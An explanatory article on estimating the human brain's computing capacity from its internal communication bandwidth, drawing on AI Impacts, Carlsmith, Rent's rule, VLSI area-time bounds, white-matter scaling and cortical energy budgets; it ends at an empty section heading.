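# Communication Bandwidth as a Measure of the Human Brain's Capacity

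## What it means to measure a brain by its internal traffic

Communication bandwidth is the amount of information a system can move per second over a given distance. Computer makers list it on data sheets, along with memory size and arithmetic speed. The human brain's capacity has to be estimated, and most people who have tried have estimated how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to do what the brain does. A smaller group of researchers instead estimates how much information passes between the parts of a brain each second and compares it with what computers can move. Some of them then use the comparison to infer the brain's computing power.

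The interest in traffic comes from computing, where fetching a number can take far more energy than computing with it. A processor may use about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule) to add two 32-bit numbers, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, some 64,000 times as much, according to figures that *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* takes from a review by Dally and colleagues. Memory has also fallen behind in speed. Between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic of NVIDIA's graphics processors, which are widely used for AI, became 80 times faster while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold, as Ma and Patterson note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). If moving data limits computers as well as arithmetic does, then a comparison between computers and the brain should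 include how much data each can move.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The human brain contains roughly 100 billion (1e11) neurons, cells specialised to send and receive signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals from other neurons, and an axon, a fibre that carries signals away. Some axons are less than a millimetre long, and others cross the whole brain. A synapse is the junction where a branch of an axon meets another cell, usually on a dendrite.

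A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes or action potentials, down its axon. Pumps in the neuron's membrane keep certain ions at different concentrations inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. When incoming signals push the voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in and the voltage jumps. The jump travels along the axon to its endings. There it lets in calcium, which can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters into the narrow gap at the synapse. These chemicals bind to receptors on the receiving neuron and push its voltage toward or away from the threshold. The expected size of the push is the synapse's weight. Weights change with experience, and many neuroscientists treat them as the main place where the brain stores what it has learned. Because a spike is all-or-nothing, the information it carries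 lies, to a first approximation, in whether and when it occurs.

Carlsmith (2020) estimates that the human brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and that each neuron fires an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Grace (2015) allows an average rate of up to 2 spikes per second in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, written for the research group AI Impacts.

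Dividing the brain's synapses by its neurons gives an average of 1,000 to 10,000 outgoing synapses per neuron. This is the neuron's fan-out, the number of synapses that receive each spike it sends. If each neuron fires once per second, the brain sends 1e11 spikes per second, but its synapses receive 1e14 to 1e15. The copies carry no new information, because every synapse on an axon gets the same spike, but each copy must still be delivered and has its own effect through the synapse's weight. Two estimates of the brain's traffic can therefore differ by a factor of a thousand only because one counts spikes sent and the other counts spikes received.

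### Bits, bandwidth and operations

A bit is the information needed to pick one of two equally likely alternatives. Picking one of N such alternatives takes log2(N) bits, so a spike that could fall in any of 1,000 equally likely time slots can carry at most about 10 bits. If noise partly sets the timing, the spike carries less information than that about what caused it.

Bandwidth is the number of bits, or bytes of eight bits, sent per second, while latency is the delay before a message arrives. A lorry full of hard drives has enormous bandwidth but a latency of hours. Ma and Patterson argue that latency matters more than bandwidth for small, frequent messages crossing a big network. Spikes are extremely small, frequent messages, so a comparison on bandwidth alone may overstate how well the computer performs relative to the brain.

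The unit for arithmetic speed is FLOP/s, the number of floating point operations a machine performs per second. A floating point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. The V100, an NVIDIA processor now several generations old, performs about 1e14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith uses it as a yardstick in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the longer document behind his summary, where he also explains why FLOP/s can mislead when taken alone. A machine's arithmetic units sit idle when it cannot store the information it needs or get it to the right place in time.

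In many formal models of computing, from Turing machines to circuits, storage, movement and arithmetic are separate resources. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*, notes of conversations that Carlsmith held in 2019 and 2020 with a researcher then at OpenAI, starts from that observation. But Christiano adds that movement and arithmetic are harder to distinguish at short range, since even multiplication inside a chip consists largely of moving signals. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki goes further. *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) quotes his view that all computation in the brain consists of moving information from one place to another. If he is right, there is no clean split to measure. The practical answer is to state a distance with every bandwidth figure. An axon running from one side of the brain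 to the other is clearly there to communicate, but a voltage change that spreads a fraction of a millimetre along a dendrite, mixing with others on the way, could count as either movement or arithmetic.

### Three claims about the brain's traffic

People who cite the brain's internal traffic may mean that a simulation of the brain has to carry it, that it is what limits the brain's performance, or that it indicates how much the brain computes. These claims are easy to confuse, and they need different evidence.

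The claim about simulation is the easiest to defend. If a program represents each neuron and passes each spike to its targets, the computer must deliver spikes as fast as the brain does to run in real time. In this sense, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) calls its count of spike deliveries a lower bound on the communication a simulation needs. (TEPS, traversed edges per second, measures how fast a computer follows links in a large network.) Existing simulations give the claim some support. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) judge that the main hardware obstacles to simulating brains on the scale of a mammal's are memory capacity and the bandwidth of the links between processors, and no longer raw processing power.

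However, this communication requirement applies to simulating a brain spike by spike. A program that did everything a person can do without copying individual neurons would not need to move the same traffic. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that modelling every neuron and synapse is more detail than necessary even for a fairly brain-like system, because neurons are noisy and redundant and much of their joint activity follows a few shared patterns.

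Communication limits a system's performance when extra bandwidth improves performance and extra arithmetic capacity hardly changes it. This can be checked for a computer. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool that models machine-learning hardware from first principles, varied the hardware's specifications by 10% each for an 8-billion-parameter language model producing text for a single user on one graphics processor. Increasing memory bandwidth by 10% cut the delay per word-fragment by 8.8%, while increasing peak arithmetic by 10% made no difference. No one can run the equivalent test on a person, which would mean widening their axons by 10% and measuring whether they think faster.

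That leaves indirect arguments, and AI Impacts offers three. First, the brain is a large computer, and large computers tend to run short of communication capacity first, because the number of connections needed for all processors to reach one another quickly grows faster than the number of processors. Second, computing tasks that resemble the brain's tend to hit the same limit. Third, the brain devotes substantial resources to communication. The group estimates that communication uses at least 10% of the brain's energy, and axons make up a substantial share of its mass. *Towards principles of brain network organization and function* (2024) reports that some findings suggest communication takes more of the brain's resources than computation does.

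The large amount of resources the brain devotes to communication is weaker evidence of a communication bottleneck than it seems. AI Impacts reasons that evolution would have moved those resources elsewhere if communication were not highly valuable at the margin. But if evolution allocated energy well, an extra unit would bring about the same improvement in axons as anywhere else. The heavy use of energy on axons would then show that wiring takes a lot of energy and is worth having, but not that it is the one thing limiting the brain. The inference from large computers to the brain also has a gap, because different architectures can have different bottlenecks. AI Impacts concedes this for the reverse inference, noting that a brain limited by communication would only weakly imply that a computer of similar ability is too.

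Carlsmith's argument from communication bandwidth to computing power has two premises. The first is that the brain has a certain profile of communication bandwidth, and the second is that if it has that profile, some number of FLOP/s is probably enough to match what it can do. Neuroscience can supply the profile but not its link to FLOP/s, which in practice comes from computers, whose designers also divide limited energy and space between moving data and processing it. Carlsmith lists reasons to doubt that this link carries over to the brain. The best balance between communication and computation differs from task to task, the balance in actual machines has shifted over the years, and evolution worked under constraints that chip designers do not share.

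Any of the three claims can hold while another fails. If the brain's axons had plenty of spare capacity, communication would not limit the brain, but a spike-by-spike simulation would still have to deliver every spike. If living cells did large amounts of very efficient computation internally, as Open Philanthropy's notes allow, the traffic between neurons would be unchanged, and an estimate of computing power based on it would be too low.

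### Where the method came from

In May 2015, AI Impacts published an estimate of the total communication within a human brain, and it knew of no earlier one. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and the researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had already estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, and had used their figures to predict when computers would match the brain. AI Impacts treated the brain as a network and counted the spikes arriving at synapses. Its estimate for the brain was between one and about thirty times the figure for the best supercomputer of the day.

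Part of the appeal of measuring communication was that spikes seemed much easier to count than operations. A spike is a definite physical event that electrodes can detect, and spikes appear to account for nearly all of the brain's long-distance communication. Counting operations means first deciding what an operation is, and that requires knowing how the brain represents its computations, which nobody knows in detail. The arrival of one spike at one synapse might be equivalent to a single multiplication, or it might take a hundred operations to capture the chemistry that matters, which would make the estimated total a hundred times larger.

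Errors in the estimated information per spike affect the total much less, because information grows with the logarithm of the number of alternatives. If a neuron can time its spikes twice as precisely as assumed, each spike carries one extra bit. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano calculates that a thousandfold change, from millisecond to microsecond timing, only doubles his figure from about 10 bits per spike to about 20. Other channels could also change the total, including diffusing chemicals, non-neuronal cells called glia, and the electric fields around active neurons. Christiano expects all of these to carry less than axons do, because the brain would be unlikely to devote so much energy and volume to axons if it had a better channel.

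AI Impacts gave another reason, which it had not investigated. Custom chips can speed up a particular kind of arithmetic enormously, so a forecast based on general-purpose computers may predict too late a date. The group expected custom hardware to improve communication less, which would make a forecast based on traffic less prone to this error.

When announcing the estimate, Grace wrote that how often synapses convey spikes had proved too hard to discover, so the calculation uses the average firing rate of neurons instead. The two rates would differ if neurons that fire often had more or fewer synapses than those that fire rarely. The final range spans a factor of about 35, mostly because that firing rate is uncertain. AI Impacts also valued its figure as a relatively independent check on the operation counts, but it is only partly independent, because many of those counts start from the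 same product of synapses and firing rate.

The approach got its present name, the "communication method", five years later in a report by Carlsmith. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted to know what can be inferred from the brain about the computing power advanced AI would need, and Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on the question. His report sorts the available arguments into four methods. One adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms. Another scales up from a region, such as the retina, whose function computers can already approximate, and a third calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy use and the laws of physics. The report covers the communication method last, in a few pages that draw on AI Impacts' estimate and rough figures from Christiano.

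Carlsmith says he had not vetted those numbers and put little weight on them. He included them mostly in the hope that someone would take the work further, and he suggested two first steps. One is to estimate the bandwidth available in the brain at different distances. The other is to find out what determines the balance between communication and computation in engineered machines across different tasks, and how much of that would apply to a brain.

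## Theory: why connections can limit a large computer or brain

AI Impacts thought that communication limits the brain partly because connections multiply faster than the units they join. How much faster depends on how the units are wired. If every unit is linked to every other, n units need n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 45 for ten units and 499,500 for a thousand. *Evolution of the human brain* gives the number as U(U − 1) for U units, which amounts to counting each direction separately. Either way, a thousand times as many units need about a million times as many links.

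Large brains have far fewer connections than this. According to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, the number of synapses per neuron stays roughly constant across brains of different sizes, so the share of possible connections that exist falls as brains grow. If a human brain has 1e10 neurons with 1e4 synapses each, two neurons picked at random have about a one-in-a-million chance of being connected. With the figures used above, 1e11 neurons and 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, the chance is ten to a hundred times smaller. Karbowski (2003), in *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?*, calculates that this chance is about 170 times lower in humans than in rats.

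Fixing the number of links per unit gets rid of the n² growth, but the wires still get longer. Suppose that units sit on a grid one millimetre apart in a cube, and that each has 100 wires running to partners picked at random from the whole machine. Each wire is a hundredth of a millimetre wide and equally thick. The average distance between two random points in a cube is about two-thirds of its side, which gives these totals:

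| Units | Side of cube | Average wire | Total wire | Wire volume as a share of the cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 cm | 0.66 cm | 660 m | 6.6% |
| 1 million | 10 cm | 6.6 cm | 6,600 km | 66% |
| 1 billion | 1 m | 66 cm | 66 million km | 660% |

The billion-unit machine would not fit at this spacing, because its wires alone would need more than six times the cube's volume. The units would have to be farther apart, which would make every wire even longer. Once wires take up nearly all the space, their volume (proportional to n times the side) roughly equals the cube's volume (the side cubed), so the side grows as the square root of n. The machine's volume then grows as n to the power 1.5, so each added unit takes more room than the one before.

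### Rent's rule

Random partners are close to the worst case. Most real networks connect each unit mainly to others nearby, and Rent's rule measures how strongly they do so. In the 1960s E. F. Rent, an employee of IBM, noticed a regularity in the company's circuits. The number of connections leaving a block of circuitry grew as a power of the number of components inside it:

T = t × g^p

Here T is the number of external connections, g the number of components, t the number of connections for a single component, and p the Rent exponent. With random wiring, p is close to 1, so a block with twice as many components has about twice as many external connections. If the components in a three-dimensional grid connect only to their neighbours, all external connections pass through the block's surface, which grows as the two-thirds power of its volume, so p is 2/3. On a flat chip wired the same way,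 p is 1/2. A block of 1,000 components has 100 times as many external connections as a single component if p is 2/3, and 1,000 times as many if p is 1.

*Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* (Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues, 2010) used two methods to measure the exponent in a benchmark chip of 440 logic gates, the nervous system of a nematode worm and two networks of human brain regions. The first method repeatedly divided each network into groups, cutting as few links as possible, and counted the links between groups. It ignores where the units are and gave 0.73 for the chip and 0.75 and 0.78 for the human networks. The second placed 5,000 boxes of random size over the physical layout and counted the links crossing their sides. It gave 0.90 for the chip and 0.83 and 0.78 for the human networks.

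In theory, the physical exponent of these networks cannot be lower than the exponent that ignores position. When the two are close, units that share many links also sit near one another. In the finer human network, which has 1,000 regions, both exponents are 0.78. The chip's larger gap is not evidence that brains have better layouts than chips, because Bassett and colleagues had to generate the chip's layout with an optimisation program. They note that the resulting exponent was worse than one previously reported for the circuit.

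All of these exponents are above 2/3, so the average wire in a three-dimensional machine must get longer as the network grows. In an efficient layout, average length grows as n to the power p − 2/3. At p = 0.78, a thousandfold increase in units makes the average wire about twice as long, compared with ten times as long under random wiring. Local connections therefore greatly reduce the problem but do not remove it.

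Bassett and colleagues also worked out what the exponent implies for the volume of wiring. Grey matter holds the brain's cell bodies and most of its synapses, while white matter consists largely of long-distance axons. They took the number of processing units to be proportional to grey matter volume, and the number of connections to be proportional to the cross-section of the white matter, which grows as its volume to the power 2/3. Putting these into Rent's rule gives

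white matter volume ∝ (grey matter volume)^(3p/2)

Based on the two human networks, white matter should scale with grey matter with an exponent of 1.24 or 1.17. Karbowski's collected comparisons between mammal species give 1.22 to 1.33. At 1.24, a brain with a thousand times as much grey matter has more than 5,000 times as much white matter. This is consistent with *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, which reports that white matter rises from an estimated 11% of the brain in mice to about 40% in humans.

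The agreement is encouraging, but the human data are coarse. One network has only 104 regions, with links inferred from how the regions' volumes vary together across 259 people. The other comes from scans of five people, using a method that tends to miss long fibres. A link means only that two regions are connected, whether by a thousand axons or a million, so the exponents do not directly describe bandwidth. A single exponent for all mammals may also be too simple. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* finds that rodent and primate brains follow different scaling rules, and that white matter axons thicken quickly as the rodent cortex gains neurons.

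The brain's regions could be connected with much less wire. When Bassett and colleagues kept the 1,000 regions in place and reconnected them with the shortest possible links, average link length fell by more than half. Random reconnection more than doubled it. But the shortest wiring lowered the Rent exponent from 0.78 to 0.57, leaving far fewer links between distant groups. High-performance processors have higher exponents than simple memory circuits, and Bassett and colleagues suggest that brains similarly gain processing capacity from the extra wire. *Spatial Embedding Imposes Constraints on the Network Architectures of Neural Systems* (2018) reports that computer models that reward both short wiring and efficient communication produce networks more like real ones than models that only save wire.

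### Cutting a machine in two

Rent's rule describes how machines tend to be built. Chip theory also has a limit that no design can beat, which comes from imagining a cut through the machine and asking how much information has to cross it. Thompson (1984), in *Area-Time Complexity for VLSI*, gives a short proof. (VLSI, or very large scale integration, means putting a great many components on one chip.)

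Take a rectangular chip, measure its length L and width W in wire-widths, and let each wire carry one bit per time step. A cut across the width severs at most about W wires, so at most WT bits can cross it in T steps. If the task requires I bits to cross, then WT ≥ I. A cut along the length gives LT ≥ I in the same way. Multiplying the two, and writing A for the area LW, gives

A × T² ≥ I²

Suppose a computation must move a million bits from one half of a chip to the other. A chip 1,000 wires wide and 1,000 long can move 1,000 bits across its middle in each step, so it needs at least 1,000 steps. To finish in 500 steps, the chip must be twice as wide and twice as long, which takes four times the area. This limit does not depend on arithmetic speed, so faster arithmetic would not speed up a chip that has already reached it.

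The bound matters most for tasks that mix information from across the whole input, such as sorting, where any number in the input may end up anywhere in the output, and the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. For N inputs, and under some assumptions about how the data enter the chip, both tasks require A × T² to grow at least as fast as N² log² N. This limit applies to any algorithm because it depends only on the information that has to cross the chip. *A Complexity Theory for VLSI* (Thompson, 1980) describes circuits that come close to the limit with different trade-offs between area and time. One design is very fast but takes up an area of nearly N², while a grid of locally connected units needs an area of only about N log² N but takes roughly √N steps.

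The same reasoning works in three dimensions. Each cut is now a surface, and the bound becomes V² × T³ ≥ I³, where V is the machine's volume. Halving the time takes about 2.8 times the volume, compared with four times the area on a flat chip. A solid brain can therefore move information across its middle more easily than a flat chip can.

In the brain, the obvious place to cut is between the two hemispheres. Most of the axons between them run through the corpus callosum, a thick band of fibres. If each fibre fires once per second and each spike carries 10 bits, a million fibres carry 10 million bits per second, however much processing each hemisphere does. Counting fibres and spikes gives an upper limit on how much information the hemispheres can exchange.

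To show that the ceiling limits thought, one would also need to know how many bits have to cross, which is the other half of Thompson's argument. Thompson could calculate this for sorting because sorting has an exact definition, but nobody has a comparable figure for understanding a sentence or recognising a face. If one hemisphere can do most of a task alone, very few bits have to cross, and a narrow connection doesn't limit the task.

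### Delay and Ringo's argument

In Thompson's bound, a bit crosses a wire in one step, whatever the wire's length. In a brain, length greatly affects the delay. Most long axons have a fatty insulating sheath called myelin, and their conduction speed is proportional to their diameter. The delay between two regions is therefore proportional to the axon's length divided by its diameter.

If a brain becomes ten times wider, its volume grows a thousandfold. An axon that crosses it has to be ten times longer, and also ten times thicker to keep delays the same. The axon's volume therefore also grows a thousandfold (ten times for length and a hundred times for cross-section). The larger brain can fit no more of these axons than the smaller one, even though it has hundreds of times as many neurons to connect.

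In real brains, delays grow with brain size. Karbowski cites measurements from six mammals in which the average diameter of callosal axons rises only as the 0.066 power of grey matter volume, so a thousandfold increase in volume makes them about 1.6 times thicker. From macaques to humans, the expected delay between hemispheres doubles and the range of delays roughly triples, according to *Evolution amplified processing with temporally dispersed slow neuronal connectivity in primates* (2009).

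From this kind of scaling, the neuroscientist James Ringo (1991) argued in *Neuronal interconnection as a function of brain size* that as a brain gets larger, each cell must communicate directly with a smaller fraction of the others. Ringo, Doty and colleagues (1994) added an argument about time in *Time is of the essence*. They estimated that an average myelinated fibre between the two temporal lobes, at the sides of the human brain, takes more than 25 milliseconds to carry a signal one way. A single crossing may be tolerable, but a computation that passes results back and forth five times would need at least a quarter of a second for travel alone.

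A few thick callosal fibres are much faster than most. Ringo and colleagues' argument therefore applies to tasks that need both quick exchanges between hemispheres and more capacity than those few fibres provide. They proposed that the circuits for such tasks gather in one hemisphere, making large brains specialised by side, and predicted strong specialisation in elephants and whales.

Their supporting simulation is weak. They trained artificial neural networks whose two halves exchanged signals in either one or ten time steps, then removed the connections between the halves. When the networks had little time to answer, those with slow connections lost less performance, which suggested that their halves had learned to work more independently. Cipollini and Cottrell (2013), in *Uniquely human developmental timing may drive cerebral lateralization and interhemispheric coupling*, reanalysed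 the result and found that the curves of lost performance over time became indistinguishable when one was shifted by nine steps, the difference in delay. The simulation therefore showed only that communication started later. The two halves also shared output units, which left a fast path between them after the connections were removed.

Cipollini and Cottrell also cite evidence from real brains. Animals with small brains have specialised hemispheres too, and matching areas on the two sides of the human brain show strongly correlated activity even where thin, slow fibres connect them. They think unreliable timing during childhood, while callosal fibres are still maturing, explains specialisation better than long delays in adults. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* raises the possibility that long conduction times may be useful, and not just an unavoidable result of brain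 size.

The claim that larger brains connect more locally has better support than the claim that delay is the reason. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* (Hänggi, Fövenyi and colleagues, 2014) used brain scans to trace fibre paths in 138 people. Larger brains had clearly more connections within each hemisphere but only slightly more between hemispheres, and the pattern held for men and women separately. The scans cannot show whether delay is the reason, because a shortage of space for long axons would produce the same pattern.

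### When a cost is a bottleneck

Long-distance communication therefore takes a lot of resources in a large brain, but that alone does not make it the bottleneck. The same limitation applies to AI Impacts' argument from the resources the brain devotes to axons.

Suppose a machine must perform one operation for every bit it moves. Moving a bit takes seven units of energy, an operation takes three, and the machine has 100 units available each second. The best design moves ten bits and performs ten operations per second. It uses 70% of its energy on communication, but it reaches its limits on communication and computation at the same time, so adding only wires or only arithmetic units would not help. In other machines, one resource can partly replace the other, for instance when a machine recomputes a result instead of fetching it. An efficient design for such a machine balances the two, as a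 brain would if evolution allocated its energy well.

Karbowski's analysis suggests that brains make compromises of this kind. It relates the ratio of white to grey matter to the number of distinct areas in the cortex (K), the chance that two areas are connected (Q) and the delay between them (τ):

white matter / grey matter ∝ (grey matter)^(−0.1) × K³ × Q^(3/2) / τ²

The number of cortical areas grows roughly as the 0.4 power of grey matter volume, so a thousandfold larger cortex has about 16 times as many. If connectivity and delay stayed the same, the ratio of white to grey matter would rise about 2,000-fold. Under one set of Karbowski's estimates, delay rises fourfold and connectivity falls to about a seventh, so the ratio rises only about sevenfold. The measured exponents for white matter imply a five- to tenfold rise. However, Karbowski had axon lengths for only four species, and another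 estimate of how axon length scales leaves connectivity almost unchanged. Even so, larger brains appear to have both proportionally more white matter and longer delays, as an efficient design would if both were disadvantages.

Using a large share of resources on communication does indicate that more efficient wiring would be valuable. In the simple machine, halving the energy needed to move a bit would let a redesigned version perform about 15 operations per second, while halving the energy of an operation would allow only about 12. If axons use a large share of a brain's energy and space, then making them more efficient or faster, as myelin does, would have been a large evolutionary advantage.

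## Anatomy and energy: what the brain spends on communication

Measurements of the space that axons take up and estimates of the energy that signals use both suggest that communication takes a large share of the brain's resources. The share depends on what counts as communication, and for energy it ranges from about a sixth to nearly all.

### Wiring inside the grey matter

Axons and dendrites fill somewhat more than half of the space in grey matter. Chklovskii, Schikorski and Stevens (2002), in *Wiring Optimization in Cortical Circuits*, measured their share of the neuropil, the dense tissue between cell bodies and blood vessels. They sorted 4,837 cross-sections of cell parts by type in electron microscope images from three regions of the mouse brain. Axons and dendrites, which they call wire, filled 59% of the neuropil in visual cortex, 62% in olfactory cortex and 54% in the hippocampus.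 The share for grey matter as a whole is between 50% and 66%, depending on whether cell bodies and blood vessels count as wire.

These figures are close to a theoretical optimum of 60%. Most axons within grey matter lack myelin, and the speed of a signal in such an axon grows only as the square root of its diameter. Thicker axons are faster, but they also push everything else apart, so every axon has to be longer. Suppose all the wire becomes 1% thicker. Signals then travel about 0.5% faster. If wire fills a fraction φ of the tissue and everything else keeps its size, distances grow by about 2φ/(3 − φ) percent. When φ is 0.3, distances grow by only 0.22%, so signals arrive sooner. When φ is 0.8, distances grow by 0.73%, so they arrive later. The two effects cancel when

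2φ / (3 − φ) = 1/2, which gives φ = 3/5

The same fraction also maximises the number of synapses that fit into the tissue if delays stay fixed. Chklovskii and colleagues caution that evolution may have optimised something else and produced this match as a side effect. *Cortical composition hierarchy driven by spine proportion economical maximization* (2015) explores one alternative, economy in dendritic spines (the small protrusions on which many synapses sit). It divides the cortex into five components instead of two, wire and everything else.

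Counting all of this wire as communication is generous, because dendrites combine signals as well as carrying them. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) lists figures for the human cortex that allow a rough split. A cubic millimetre contains about 4 kilometres of axon, averaging 0.3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in diameter, and 400 metres of dendrite, averaging 0.9 micrometres. If both are treated as cylinders, axons fill about 28% of the cortex and dendrites about 25%. Counting only axons therefore roughly halves the share of grey matter used for communication.

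### White matter and long fibres

White matter, with its long-distance axons, is easier to classify. It makes up 44% of the human cortex's volume, according to *Communication in Neuronal Networks* (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003). The paper also includes Zhang and Sejnowski's data on 59 mammal species, in which white matter volume grows as the 1.23 power of grey matter volume.

If every square millimetre of cortex sends out the same number of long fibres, all equally thick, a simple calculation gives almost exactly this exponent. Cortical thickness grows only as the 0.10 power of grey matter volume, so cortical area and the number of fibres grow as the 0.90 power. Average fibre length is proportional to the brain's width, which grows as the 1/3 power. White matter volume is proportional to the number of fibres times their average length, so its exponent is 0.90 + 0.33, or 1.23. On this account,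 white matter grows faster than grey matter because larger brains keep the same long-distance capacity for each patch of cortex, over longer distances.

Later work casts doubt on this explanation. In *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species*, Mota, Dos Santos and colleagues (2019) compared several groups of mammals and found no universal relationship between white and grey matter volumes. They also concluded that white matter is not optimised to minimise wiring. Instead, the equation that predicts the degree of cortical folding also predicts the ratio of white to grey matter, regardless of how many neurons the cortex has.

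Groups of animals with similar exponents can also differ greatly in their wiring. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* reports exponents of 1.25 for rodents and 1.18 for primates, but doubling the number of cortical neurons roughly quadruples white matter in rodents and only about doubles it in primates.

Among primates, the capacity for long-distance communication within the brain seems to grow more slowly than the cortex. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* compares brain scans of 14 species. In the galago, a small primate, the corpus callosum has one square centimetre of cross-section for every 90 square centimetres of cortex. In humans, it has one for every 211. Since callosal fibres do not appear to get thinner in larger brains, a patch of human cortex probably has fewer fibres to the other hemisphere than an equally large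 patch of galago cortex.

Anatomists usually put the number of fibres in the human corpus callosum at around 200 million, or about one for every hundred neurons in the cortex. Aboitiz, Scheibel and colleagues (1992), in *Fiber composition of the human corpus callosum*, measured the density of fibres of different sizes in ten parts of the callosum in 20 human brains. Thin fibres were densest near the front, became sparser toward the rear of the middle section, and then denser again. Aboitiz and Montiel, in *Hundred million years of interhemispheric communication*, report that the parts connecting sensory areas tend to have more thick, heavily myelinated fibres than those connecting higher-order areas. They suggest that sensory areas need faster exchanges between the hemispheres.

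Faster fibres take up much more space. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports diameters from 0.16 to 9 micrometres in three human brains. If speed is proportional to diameter, a signal in the thickest of these fibres travels about 56 times as fast as one in the thinnest. But the thickest fibre has more than 3,000 times the cross-section, so thousands of thin fibres could fit in its place. The volume of white matter is therefore a poor guide to its bandwidth unless the thickness of the fibres is also known.

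Particular areas of the cortex can be connected by surprisingly few axons. Rosen and Halgren (2022), in *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, traced fibre paths in brain scans and used the measured density of callosal fibres to convert the results into numbers of axons. Their median estimate was about 6,200 axons between two areas in the same hemisphere and 1,300 between areas in opposite hemispheres. Both numbers are smaller than the 17,500 synapses that Lennie estimates for the average human cortical neuron.

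Even well-known pathways may contain few direct connections. Rosen and Halgren estimate that less than 5% of the axons in the main bundles between Broca's and Wernicke's areas, both important for language, connect those two areas. Their totals assume that axons are as dense elsewhere in the white matter as in the corpus callosum. If these totals are roughly right, most of the cortex's wiring is local, and long-distance links carry only a small part of each area's neural activity.

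### Energy budgets for the cortex

Cells get energy by breaking down a molecule called ATP. When a neuron sends or receives a signal, sodium ions flow in, and the neuron's pumps use one ATP molecule for every three ions they push back out. Researchers can therefore estimate the energy a signal uses from the number of sodium ions that enter.

David Attwell and Simon Laughlin published an influential budget of this kind in 2001. It covered the rat's cortex and assumed that neurons fire four times per second on average. For spikes, they relied on work on the giant axon of the squid, which lets in about four times as much sodium as a spike strictly needs. Later recordings showed that the main neurons of the mammalian cortex let in only about 24% more than the minimum. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, recalculated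 the budget with the lower figure, which cut the share for spikes by more than half:

| Process | Attwell and Laughlin, share of signalling energy | Howarth and colleagues, share of signalling energy | Howarth and colleagues, share of all energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% | 16% |
| Currents in receiving neurons | 34% | 50% | about 37% |
| Releasing and recycling transmitters | 6% | 9% | about 7% |
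| Resting potentials | 13% | 20% | 15% |
| Housekeeping | not included | not included | 25% |

Resting potentials are the voltages that cells maintain between signals. Housekeeping covers work such as replacing proteins. Its 25% share is an assumption, and estimates for the whole brain go as high as 50%.

More recent reviews also attribute less of the brain's energy use to spikes and more to synapses than early budgets did, though the exact shares are still uncertain. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* accepts that older budgets overestimated the energy used by spikes, and adds that they may have underestimated the energy synapses use to recycle the small packets that hold transmitters. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* notes that early budgets assumed a spike releases transmitter less often than it does, which may also have led them to underestimate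 the energy synapses use.

*Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors* attributes 80% of the brain's energy use to synapses, well above the 44% that Howarth and colleagues give for the cortex. It also puts axons' share of neurons' energy use at 18% to 40%. Only the bottom of that range is compatible with 80% for synapses, unless the two figures count some of the same energy.

### Is a synapse communicating or computing?

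Even a perfect energy budget would not settle how much energy the brain uses for communication, because the largest item, the currents in receiving neurons, is hard to classify. These currents can be considered communication, since a message that has no effect on the receiver has not really arrived. But they also apply each synapse's weight and combine the results, which an artificial neural network does by multiplication and addition, so they can be considered computation too.

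The share of the cortex's energy that goes to communication depends heavily on what counts as communication. With the revised figures, it is 16% if only spikes count, about 23% with the release and recycling of transmitters, and 60% with the currents in receiving neurons as well.

Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) tried to explain why a neuron, under common simplifying assumptions, seems to use more than 100 million times the minimum energy that physics allows for the signal transformation it performs. They separated communication from computation within the neuron and defined computation much more narrowly. Under that definition, communication accounts for 99.998% of the energy, leaving one part in 50,000 for computation, and one aspect of the computation is close to the physical limit.

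The difference between 16% and 99.998% comes from how computation is defined. Disagreements about ion flows are far too small to explain it, since they have changed the main shares by a factor of only about two. A claim that the brain uses most of its energy on communication therefore means little without a definition. For comparisons with computers, the middle definition, which gives about 23%, seems the most useful. It counts sending a signal as far as the synapse as communication, and weighting and adding signals as computation, as a chip designer would. But it leaves out the energy needed to keep axons ready to fire.

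That energy can be large, as in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. It contains huge numbers of tiny granule cells, each with an axon about 4.5 millimetres long and only about four incoming excitatory connections. Howarth and colleagues estimate that a granule cell uses 71% of its signalling energy on its resting potential, which keeps the long, thin axon charged, and 10% on spikes. Counting only spikes would therefore miss most of the energy this wiring uses. In the cerebellar cortex as a whole, resting potentials take 54% of signalling energy, compared with 20% in the cerebral cortex.

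### How much traffic the energy supply allows

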